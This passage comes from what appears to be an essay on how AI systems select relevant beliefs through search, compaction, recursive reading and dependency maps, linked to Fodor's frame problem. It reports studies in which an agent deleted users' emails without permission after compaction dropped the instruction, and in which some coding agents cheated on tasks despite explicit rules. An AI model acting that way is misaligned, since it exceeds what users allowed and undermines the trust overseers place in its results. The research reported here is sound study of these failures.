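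They then used the full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages. The accuracy of a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and none of the other methods made up the loss. The tool agent also showed no clear benefit on 714 further Wikipedia claims. A second search isn't enough by itself, though a stronger model might write better follow-up queries.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports mixed results for a system that runs a second search only when the model requests one, which happened for between a quarter and a third of claims. Compared with a single search, accuracy rose from 38.1% to 47.6% on 63 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a gain of only six claims, and fell from 60.0% to 56.4% on 55 claims from ClimateCheck, a loss of only two. The second search also returned eight passages rather than three, so the gain may come partly from reading more.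 When the experimenters supplied the correct evidence, accuracy was 87.3% on AVeriTeC and 70.9% on ClimateCheck, so much of the error came from the searches failing to find that evidence.

A system that looks for contradictions also has to keep searching after it finds support for a claim. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, give the example of a French nobleman who received a title in 1515. One Wikipedia article supports that date, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia puts it 23 years earlier. A fact-checker that trusts Wikipedia can stop at the first article and miss the table. Similarly, if the clinic's assistant stops at an old reminder that gives Friday, it won't reach the rota.

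Their system, CLAIRE, alternates between searching and checking, so that what it learns from one passage can guide the next search. It can also look up whether two passages concern the same person, which would have helped the bookshop tell its two John Smiths apart. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools. Each editor checked one article with CLAIRE and a different one without it.

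CLAIRE is less reliable without human review. When Semnani and colleagues ran it on 700 random facts from Wikipedia, it flagged 44, of which people confirmed 23 as real contradictions. On a harder test set, it gave a contradicted fact a higher inconsistency score than a consistent one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Compaction

In compaction, the model selects from text it has already read. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service in which Claude summarises older turns when the developer requests it or when the conversation reaches a set number of tokens. According to Anthropic, the automatic trigger can be set no lower than 50,000 tokens. Developers can also write their own instructions for the summary and compact at natural breaks, such as after every few support tickets.

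In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, compaction starts by default when the conversation fills 90% of the window. UK AISI's *Compaction* adds that if the model has a memory tool, the software first warns it to save anything worth keeping. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a simpler method that deletes old tool results or old reasoning by rule, without writing a summary. Such a rule could delete the rota if the assistant looked it up early in the conversation.

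The saving can be large. Suppose a conversation has reached 200,000 tokens and will last ten more short turns. Without compaction, the model processes about 2 million tokens over those turns. If it spends 200,000 tokens on writing a 5,000-token summary, the ten turns add only about 50,000 more. (Many providers charge less for text that the model has processed recently, so the saving in money may be smaller.)

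Compaction can make checking harder because it happens before the draft exists. Suppose the assistant reads the leaflet at nine, compacts the conversation at eleven and answers the patient's question at noon. The check works only if the eleven o'clock summary kept the rule about Dr Rao, although nobody had asked about infusions yet. A developer who expects such questions can instruct the model to keep every rule about staffing. But with the service in OpenAI's *Compaction*, the developer can't check whether the summary kept the rule, because the server returns the compacted conversation in encrypted form.

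### Reading in parts

The model could instead leave the full text outside its window and read whichever parts it needs. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, developed a method that works as follows:

1. The software stores the whole text as a variable in a programming environment. The model sees only basic facts about it, such as its length and first few words.
2. The model writes code to search the text, split it up or print parts of it.
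3. The code can call a language model on any part, including inside a loop, and save the results as new variables.
4. The model sees the beginning of whatever the code prints, then writes more code.
5. The process ends when the code stores a final answer.

At the clinic, the code could go through every file and ask a fresh copy of the model whether that file contains anything about infusions or the staff who give them. The main model could then compare the answers.

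The table gives results for GPT-5, a 2025 model, as percentages, along with the average cost per task. Questions in BrowseComp-Plus require evidence from several of 1,000 documents, which total 6 to 11 million tokens. In OOLONG, the model must classify almost every entry in a 131,000-token text and combine the results. OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider almost every pair of entries in a 32,000-token text.

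| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in the window | 0 (too long) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Agent with keyword search | 51.0 ($0.71) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
| Code, but no calls to a model | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Code with calls to a model | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
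| Calls nested up to three deep | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

The OOLONG-Pairs test is the most like looking for contradictions, because the model has to compare statements with each other. The text fits easily in GPT-5's window, but GPT-5 scored almost zero when it read the text directly. Compaction didn't help, though a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries. A program that works through the pairs one by one doesn't depend on the model noticing them all at once. The test has only 20 questions, so the exact scores are uncertain.

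The calls to a model add little when the task is to find a few documents among many. Most of the gain on BrowseComp-Plus came from keeping the text outside the context window. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0% on BrowseComp-Plus when it had the text in a file, but only 4.8% on OOLONG-Pairs.

Zhang and colleagues found that a typical run cost less than giving GPT-5 the text directly, but a few runs went badly and cost far more, which raised the average. Nesting the calls more deeply helped some models but not others. The OOLONG score of Qwen3-Coder, an open model, fell from 48.0% with one level of calls to 26.0% with two. Zhang and colleagues explain that this model often writes faulty code and nested calls give it more chances to do so.

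Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated the experiment with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of calls improved accuracy on complex reasoning, but adding a second level or using the method for simple searches lowered accuracy. In one comparison, the time needed rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5 seconds.

Training can make the method more reliable. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 examples of a larger model working this way, and its scores on the four main tests rose by a median of 28%.

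Dividing the text makes the second search difficult again. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that each call receives only its own piece of the work and returns only its answer. If a call checks whether the rota mentions infusions, it correctly returns no, and the main model never receives the fact about Dr Rao's Fridays. To find the conflict, the main model has to read the answer about the leaflet first, then search the files again for information about Dr Rao.

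The model has to choose a question and narrow the files down before it compares passages in groups of three, because there are too many groups to compare them all. Even 200 passages make 1,313,400 groups.

### Recording what each claim rests on

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a map of the claims in a conversation and the claims each one depends on, instead of selecting text like the methods described so far. A language model called the Interpreter reads each message and classifies what it does, such as reporting an observation, proposing a hypothesis, supporting or undermining an earlier claim, or revising one. An ordinary program then updates the map.

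Suppose the clinic's assistant has an old rota on which Dr Rao works on Fridays. The map might look like this:

| Record | Claim | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dr Rao must be on site for infusions | |
| 2 | Dr Rao is on site on Friday | |
| 3 | The clinic can give an infusion on Friday | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | The patient's next infusion is on Friday | 3 |
| 5 | The patient needs a lift home on Friday | 4 |
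| 6 | The car park is open on Friday | |

A nurse then writes that Dr Rao no longer works on Fridays. The Interpreter classifies this as a revision of record 2, and the program marks that record as abandoned. To find out what else is in doubt, the program looks for every record that rests directly on record 2. If Dep(α) is the set of records that α rests on, the records directly affected by withdrawing β are

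Affected(β) = {α : β ∈ Dep(α)}

This gives record 3. The program repeats the step with record 3 to get record 4, then with record 4 to get record 5. Records 1 and 6 don't depend on record 2, so they aren't affected. The program reports the affected records but doesn't delete them, since the infusion might still be on Friday for some other reason.

To check a draft, the program follows the links in the other direction. If the assistant drafts a reply repeating that the infusion is on Friday, the program starts at record 4, goes to record 3 and then to records 1 and 2. It accepts a draft only if every record along the way is still valid, so it rejects this one. The check takes time proportional to the size of the map and needs no language model. In conversations of up to 2,000 turns, finding what a withdrawn claim affects took less than a millionth of a second.

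He and colleagues also used the map to choose what a model reads before it answers. In one test, a model receives a long list of facts and has to answer from the current ones. Later facts replace more than a third of the list. The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024.

| What the model reads | Questions that need one fact | Questions that need several linked facts |
|---|---|---|
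| Results of a search through all the facts | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| Results of the same search through current facts only | 98.0 | 22.8 |
| Current facts reached by following links | 97.0 | 71.5 |

On questions about one fact, all of the improvement comes from removing outdated facts. On questions about linked facts, most of it comes from following links from one fact to the next, which serves the same purpose as a second search.

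The benefit was smaller in long, open-ended conversations. When the conversation had later revised something relevant, five models, mostly from 2024, scored an average of 0.249 with the map and 0.202 with an ordinary search. When nothing relevant had changed, they averaged 0.347 with the map and 0.353 with the search.

The Interpreter used about 97,000 tokens to build the map from a list of facts only 6,000 tokens long. Each question then needed fewer than 200 tokens, so after about 16 questions, this approach had used fewer tokens in total than rereading the whole list each time.

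### When the map is wrong

The idea goes back to truth maintenance systems, which the computer scientist Jon Doyle introduced in 1979. These programs also store the reasons for each belief, the kind of record-keeping Millgram defended against Harman.

In Doyle's system, a belief can have several separate justifications and survives as long as one of them holds, whereas a record in He and colleagues' map holds only if everything it depends on holds. Suppose the appointment book and a letter both list the appointment for Friday, and the Interpreter links both to the same record. If the clinic withdraws the letter, the program will flag the Friday appointment even though the book still supports it. The map can avoid this by keeping a separate record of the appointment for each source.

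A truth maintenance system gets its reasons from a problem-solving program, which reports them as it draws each conclusion, while the Interpreter in He and colleagues' system has to infer them from what people write. He and colleagues prove that their program finds every record that the map lists as depending on a withdrawn claim, but they don't prove that the map is right.

The Interpreter did very well on tests with clearly stated changes. In one, it recorded a removal for 4,355 of the 4,361 edits that withdrew a relevant premise. It did worse on a scripted conversation in which three engineers look for the cause of a system failure. With the most helpful instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 classified 63% of the 13 messages exactly right, but only 30% of the four that marked an important change in what the engineers believed or were considering. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 52% and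 50%.

A nurse might write, "You'll have to manage without Dr Rao at the end of the week." If the Interpreter doesn't recognise this as a revision of record 2, the program will keep accepting Friday. The program will also accept Friday if the Interpreter recorded the appointment as an observation that depends on no other record, because the program will have no links to follow.

He and his colleagues prove that the claims still standing never conflict, but the proof covers only conflicts the map records as one claim attacking another. If the leaflet, the current rota and the Friday appointment enter the map as three separate observations, all three will stand. The program has no rule for inferring that they can't all be true, so the Interpreter has to detect the contradiction when it reads the last of them.

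## Which relevant beliefs does a finite context miss?

Suppose the clinic's assistant tells a patient to come on Friday, checks its answer and finds nothing wrong. The answer looks the same whether nobody wrote down Dr Rao's hours, the search missed the rota or a summary dropped the leaflet's rule. Each cause needs a different remedy, so it helps to know which one kept the needed belief out of the context.

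| Where the belief is lost | Example | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded it | A nurse mentions Dr Rao's new hours by phone, and nobody writes them down | Recording |
| The search doesn't return it | A search for Friday infusions finds the leaflet but not the rota | Selection |
| Compaction removes or weakens it | The summary leaves out the rule about Dr Rao | Selection |
| The search returns an old version | The assistant reads last year's rota | Selection |
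| The model learned it in training but doesn't use it | The model knows that a fortnight is 14 days but repeats a leaflet's figure of 10 | Selection or noticing |

### A chain of probabilities

To catch an error, a system has to succeed at four steps in a row. It must have a record of the relevant belief, select that belief for the check, notice the conflict with the draft and repair the draft correctly. The chance of catching the error is therefore

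P(caught) = P(recorded) × P(selected) × P(noticed) × P(repaired)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If we assume values of 0.95, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the result is about 0.48. The system misses more than half of the errors, although no step fails more than 30% of the time.

With these values, perfect selection would raise the result to 0.68, while perfect recording would raise it only to 0.50. A conflict that depends on two missing statements is harder to catch. If the leaflet and the rota independently have the same chances of being recorded and selected, the result falls to about 0.32.

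### Supplying the missing statement

To find out which steps failed, someone can put the missing statement into the context window by hand and run the check again. If the model now catches the error, the system had failed to record or select the statement. If the model still misses the error, it can't notice or repair the conflict even with the statement in its context.

In the example with one missing statement, the model would catch 72% of errors when the statement is supplied (0.8 × 0.9) and 48% when it isn't. Dividing 0.48 by 0.72 gives about 0.67, the share of cases in which the system had recorded and selected the statement. For the remaining cases, checking the store would show whether the system never recorded the statement or recorded it but didn't select it.

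The test can make the model look better than it is. Pasting the rota directly below the draft strongly hints that it matters, so it's better to put it among the other retrieved passages, where a successful search would have put it. The test can explain a known mistake, but someone has to know what is missing before running it, so it can't reveal a belief that nobody has thought of.

### What never reaches the record

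Failures to record information are hard to study because they leave no trace. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest measurement, using standing instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm". A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and added any such instruction to a separate list.

The small model missed 5% to 10% of the instructions, depending on the kind of conversation. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves and stated them outright. A clinic's staff might only hint at a rule, or never mention it because everyone there knows it, so a real system would probably miss more.

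### Facts that matter only because of other facts

Suppose a user tells an assistant that he cycles to work every day, and months later mentions that he has broken his leg. When he then asks for help planning his commute, a search for "commute" will easily find that he cycles to work but may miss his broken leg, which is relevant only because people with broken legs can't cycle.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a new fact undermines an old one without openly contradicting it. In half of them, both facts concern the same subject, as when someone who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, the new fact indirectly affects a different subject, as with the broken leg. The researchers hid both facts in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. Older memory tests, such as LongMemEval and FactConsolidation, also include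 changing facts, but Chao and colleagues class their contradictions as explicit.

One of the tested systems, LightMem, stores facts from conversations and retrieves up to 20 of them for each question. When the question mentioned the old fact, LightMem retrieved the new one in 77.5% of the scenarios, so it must have stored the new fact in at least that many. When the user made an ordinary request, such as asking for a commute plan, LightMem retrieved the new fact in only 67.8%. So in at least 9.7% of the scenarios, LightMem had stored the new fact but didn't retrieve it for the ordinary request.

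### Rules that disappear in compaction

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that once compaction discards information, it doesn't reach the model for the rest of the session unless the system can look it up elsewhere. Wang and colleagues showed how this can do harm. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b (2025) to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue.

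In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction and in 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped it.

Wang and colleagues then ran a version of the supplied-statement test by repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction. Sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the missing instruction explains much of the harm but not all of it. In one published session, the summary had also changed the task to deleting spam, which repeating the instruction wouldn't correct.

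In a larger experiment, the researchers inserted 15 instructions into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of the instructions. Even for a single model, GPT-5.4-mini, the share kept ranged from 6.7% in one setting to 98% in another. Instructions near the end of the conversation usually survived better, and those about how to work fared worst. Adding the small model's separate list to the summary raised the rate of following instructions from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Each test question had two options, so 54% is only slightly better than guessing.

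In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied stronger models on long programming tasks. One task had three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The model had instructions to keep constraints in its summaries, but on average the summaries still lost rules.

| Compaction | Rules missing from the summary, out of three |
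|---|---|
| First | 0.92 |
| Tenth | 1.93 |
| Fifteenth | 2.41 |
| Thirtieth | 2.65 |

Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule that disappears is unlikely to return. Part of the increase may come from the mix of models, because the models that compacted most often may also have dropped the most rules. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

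Losing the rules didn't explain why some agents cheated, since the cheating began before the first compaction. Compacting earlier also didn't measurably lower the task scores of the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to judge. An agent can reread its program files to check its progress, but the rules were only in the conversation. A developer who looked only at the scores couldn't tell that the rules had been lost.

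Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept 81% of the users' 269 requirements in 44 real coding sessions. This is much higher than the 17% Wang and colleagues found, partly because many of the requirements described the program itself. The summaries lost only 6.2% of requirements about features, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. The two studies also used different models, and Wang and colleagues inserted their instructions into conversations about other things, so the instructions were less relevant to a summary.

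At the clinic, a summary is therefore more likely to keep "the patient needs an infusion", which describes the task, than "never book one without checking Dr Rao's hours", which only limits how the assistant may do it.

### Old facts that outrank new ones

Adding a new fact to a memory store doesn't remove the old fact it replaces. When a new fact arrived, LightMem looked up the three most similar memories, which included the old fact in 60.5% of Chao and colleagues' scenarios. But it marked only 3.3% of those old facts for updating, so both versions nearly always remained. When a question mentioned the old fact directly, LightMem ranked the old fact first in 88.2% of cases and the new one first in 5.2%.

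For direct questions, such as whether the user still cycles to work, LightMem recorded and selected the new fact in 77.5% of cases. When it did, the model answered correctly 43.9% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 34%, close to the 37% of questions the model answered correctly overall. The model failed to use the new fact more often than LightMem failed to record and select it.

Chao and colleagues also put false assumptions into some questions. For example, a question might ask for a bicycle maintenance plan that assumes the user still rides every day. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for facts about the same subject and then for knock-on effects.

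| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole history | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4, whole history | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, shortened history | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
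| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

The first three systems had both facts in the window, so no relevant fact was missing. When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised that a fact about the same subject was out of date, but it accepted most of the false assumptions. Some of the scoring may be too strict. In one scenario, finding a desert scorpion in a boot is supposed to show that a user no longer lives in Portland, but he could be travelling. Similarly, a person with a broken leg may still want a maintenance plan for his bicycle.

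When a new fact arrives, Chao and colleagues' CUPMem compares it with the old ones and searches other subjects it might affect. CUPMem then keeps each old memory, replaces it, or marks it as outdated or uncertain. This works well for questions about the old fact. But CUPMem did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary requests, so a correctly updated memory store doesn't guarantee that the model will use the update in its advice.

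Some systems keep only a short set of notes. In *Supersede* (2026), an agent rewrites its notes after each session and answers from the notes alone, so an old value that it fails to overwrite can make a later answer wrong. According to *Supersede*, OpenAI reports 75.1% success on its own test of updating outdated information, up from 9.4% in 2024. OpenAI hasn't published the test, so outsiders can't check how hard it is.

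A model can also choose the wrong version when both are in the window. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that seven models consistently favoured evidence that came earlier in the text. If a clinic lists its rotas from oldest to newest, this bias favours the outdated rota. The models' internal activity showed signs of the conflict even though their answers often failed to resolve it, so some failures may come after the model has detected the conflict.

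### When the weights and the window disagree

A model may have learned a fact in training and still not use it. Macaw, the model in the BeliefBank study, corrected its mistake about swallows after a reminder taken from its own stored answers, so it probably already had the fact it needed.

*That's Deprecated!* (2025) describes a test of what happens when text in the context window contradicts a model's background knowledge. The experimenter asks the model a question with no accompanying text and records the answer, then adds text that contradicts that answer and asks again. The experimenter then classifies the new answer by whether it follows the earlier answer, the added text or neither.

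For example, the clinic's developer could ask the model how many days are in a fortnight, then ask again with a leaflet that gives the figure as 10. If the answer changes from 14 to 10, the leaflet has overridden the model's background knowledge. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5-72B to trust memory notes, it adopted most of the false claims.

The opposite failure also occurs. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) reports evidence that models often ignore text that conflicts with what they learned in training. Augenstein adds that the weights can contain conflicting information. A developer can't solve the problem by telling the model always to trust one source, because the leaflet is more reliable than the weights on when the clinic opens but less reliable on the length of a fortnight.

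### Could any belief be relevant?

All these remedies assume that a system can tell which beliefs are relevant. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that explaining this ability was a deep problem for any theory that treats thinking as computation.

Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, distinguishes perception from thinking. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after we measure them. Fodor calls perception encapsulated because it can't draw on everything the person knows. Thinking isn't encapsulated, and it often combines information from subjects that seem unrelated.

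A check that reads only eight retrieved passages is encapsulated too. If the rota isn't among them, the Friday answer will still look right, even though the system has the rota on file.

Fodor compares thinking with scientific discovery. The first part of his argument is that no belief can be ruled out in advance as irrelevant to a question. Even a football club's fixture list becomes relevant to infusions if Dr Rao is the club's doctor and the club plays on Friday. Fodor calls a process that is open in this way isotropic.

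Second, how well the evidence supports a belief depends on the whole system of beliefs. Fodor calls this property Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. In *The Mind Almost Works That Way*, Clarke lists simplicity and centrality among the properties of whole sets of beliefs that concerned Fodor. For example, the assistant might explain the Friday conflict by supposing that the rota is out of date. That explanation is simple if only the rota is affected, but poor if the payroll, the parking records and 40 appointments all agree with the rota, and no single passage shows which is the case.

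A system that examines only some of its beliefs may therefore miss a relevant one or misjudge how well the others support its answer, but examining them all takes too long if there are very many. Fodor's argument still doesn't show that checking is hopeless, because some beliefs may be more likely to matter than others even if any of them could. An assistant that finds the rota nine times in ten is useful even if it never reads the fixture list.

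Even if people have the same limits and often overlook things, Fodor thinks the original question remains unanswered, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains. A limited agent has to ignore most of what it knows, and we still need an account of how it decides what to ignore.

### Which stones to leave unturned

Loui (1989), in *Defeasible Decisions*, describes this as the problem of knowing "which stones not to turn without turning them". If an agent must examine a belief to find out that it is irrelevant, it saves no effort by then ignoring it. If the agent first works out a rule for judging relevance, it must decide what is relevant to choosing that rule, and so on without end.

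His solution is not to begin this series of questions. The agent starts with a small argument for doing something, adds considerations as it finds them, and acts when its time runs out. He gives the example of renting an Alfa Romeo when there is a 40% chance that his department will pay. He rates the outcome at 10 if it pays and −1 if it doesn't, so the expected value is

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4

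An economy car is worth 2, so he should rent the Alfa. But then he considers how his department chairman would react, which lowers the two ratings to 8 and −4. The expected value becomes

0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × (−4) = 0.8

and the economy car is now the better choice. If he had run out of time after the first calculation, he would have rented the Alfa.

Loui accepts that such an agent will leave out some relevant considerations and include some irrelevant ones. He thinks we can still tell good search strategies from bad ones, and should do so in advance rather than during each decision. This avoids the endless series of questions, but the agent still gets no warning when the next consideration would have changed its mind. Salle and colleagues' agents were in a similar position when they had a file of everything from before compaction. An agent would have to open the file to recover a missing rule,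 but the summary might contain no sign that a rule was missing.

### Can learned associations solve the problem?

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text which things tend to go together. An embedding model can use such associations to rank thousands of passages quickly without reasoning about each one. Most of the computation happens in advance, during training, much as Loui recommends.

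A language model can generate its own search terms, which is a better reply to Fodor than the speed of search engines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a search engine can instantly find pages that mention both bananas and mandolins, but someone has to think of searching for both words. A language model may have learned that infusions usually require supervision, for instance, and search for staff rotas without having read the leaflet.

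But associations learned from other texts help least when relevance depends on an unusual local fact. Nothing in general experience connects a football fixture with an infusion. The assistant could still reach the fixture list through ordinary steps, from the infusion to Dr Rao, then to her work for the club, then to the club's matches. At each step it would have many other links to follow, and it would need a way to decide when to stop.

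Similarity scores also don't address the second part of Fodor's argument, because they rate each passage separately. They can't measure whether the payroll, parking records and appointments together make an error in the rota unlikely. A model can weigh those documents against each other only after the system has selected them.

### Do larger windows shrink the problem?

If all the clinic's files fit in the context window, the system no longer has to select among them. With the values assumed in the chain, P(selected) rises from 0.7 to 1, and the chance of catching an error rises from 0.48 to 0.68. But this assumes that the model is just as likely to notice the conflict in a longer text. If P(noticed) falls from 0.8 to 0.56, the gain disappears.

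Chao and colleagues found that models often fail at that step. GPT-5.4 averaged only 15.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better but still failed nearly half the time. The failures can't be due to a lack of space, because the conversations were no longer than 150,000 tokens and GPT-5.4 has a window of about a million. Both models date from early 2026, and the newest models may do better.

Larger windows make compaction less frequent. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, the two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average with a 160,000-token limit, and no more than twice with a 380,000-token limit. But each compaction then has more text to reduce. Wang and colleagues found that summaries of 10,000-token tool-using sessions kept up to about 90% of the users' instructions, and that the share fell as sessions got longer. They tested single compactions, so we don't know whether many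 small ones or a few large ones would lose more over a whole session.

A larger window also can't contain a telephone call that nobody wrote down. Even when it contains every relevant document, the model still has to decide which of perhaps 50,000 statements to compare with the Friday answer. Loui's problem then becomes which sentences to consider together, rather than which files to open.
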